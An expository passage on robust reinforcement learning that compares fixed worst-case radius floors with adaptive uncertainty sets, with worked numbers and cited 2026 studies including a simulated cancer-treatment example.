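A simpler version of their algorithm, with regret of order T^(2/3), uses a set that grows. The agent starts with a small ellipsoid of outcomes it considers possible and picks the action with the best worst case inside it. It repeats that action for a block of rounds (10,000 in a run of a million). If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges it to include that average. The agent never has to learn about outcomes that could occur but don't. This keeps total regret low, but the agent discovers a bad outcome only by experiencing it, so the method is unsuitable where one bad outcome could break the valve.

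Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent on related principles. It uses probabilities where it has grounds for them, and otherwise plans for the worst case over a set without weighting its members. In simple problems with no changing state, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents. Because the agent was designed to reduce worst-case regret, this shows that the method works as intended in small cases. It doesn't show that the agent would get more reward in typical ones.

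### What a floor costs

Suppose an agent can run the machine from the earlier example or take a safe job with a reward of 0.7 per step, which is worth 70 with γ = 0.99. With the total variation radius at its floor of 0.005, the machine's worst-case value is 66.9, so the agent takes the safe job. If the machine breaks down as often as the worst case assumes, the floor raises the agent's expected return by 3.1. If the machine never breaks down, the floor lowers the return by 30, and more data will not change the agent's choice.

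With a radius of 0.004, the machine's worst-case value is 71.6 and the agent runs it. The agent's choice therefore depends on the size of the floor, which is an assumption about conditions the agent hasn't seen. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) tests several radii on simulated cancer treatment. A policy trained with a radius of 0.25 kept the disease from progressing for 46.6 months on average when the evaluation used the same radius, compared with 39.1 months for a policy trained without one. The best training radius rose with the size of the shift in the evaluation. The paper therefore recommends choosing the radius based on the shifts expected in deployment, which is of little help to a doctor who can't predict them.

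Supporters of a floor argue that some errors will always remain. Appel and Kosoy point out that any class containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large. Ghosh, Atia and Wang are concerned with changes that occur only after training, such as a sudden loss of road friction in bad weather. Supporters of adaptive sets, such as Derman and colleagues, reply that an agent that always plans for the worst may never do anything useful, like the rover that wouldn't approach its goal. Dam and colleagues use a fixed radius but call their own formulation "overly conservative".

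The disagreement is largely about how well past data predict future conditions. If the machine runs for 1,000 steps without a breakdown, an agent with an adaptive set can rule out breakdown rates above about 0.003 with 95% confidence. The machine is then worth at least 77, so the agent runs it, while an agent with a floor of 0.005 still takes the safe job. But those 1,000 steps came from a new machine, so they are weak evidence about how often a worn one will break down.
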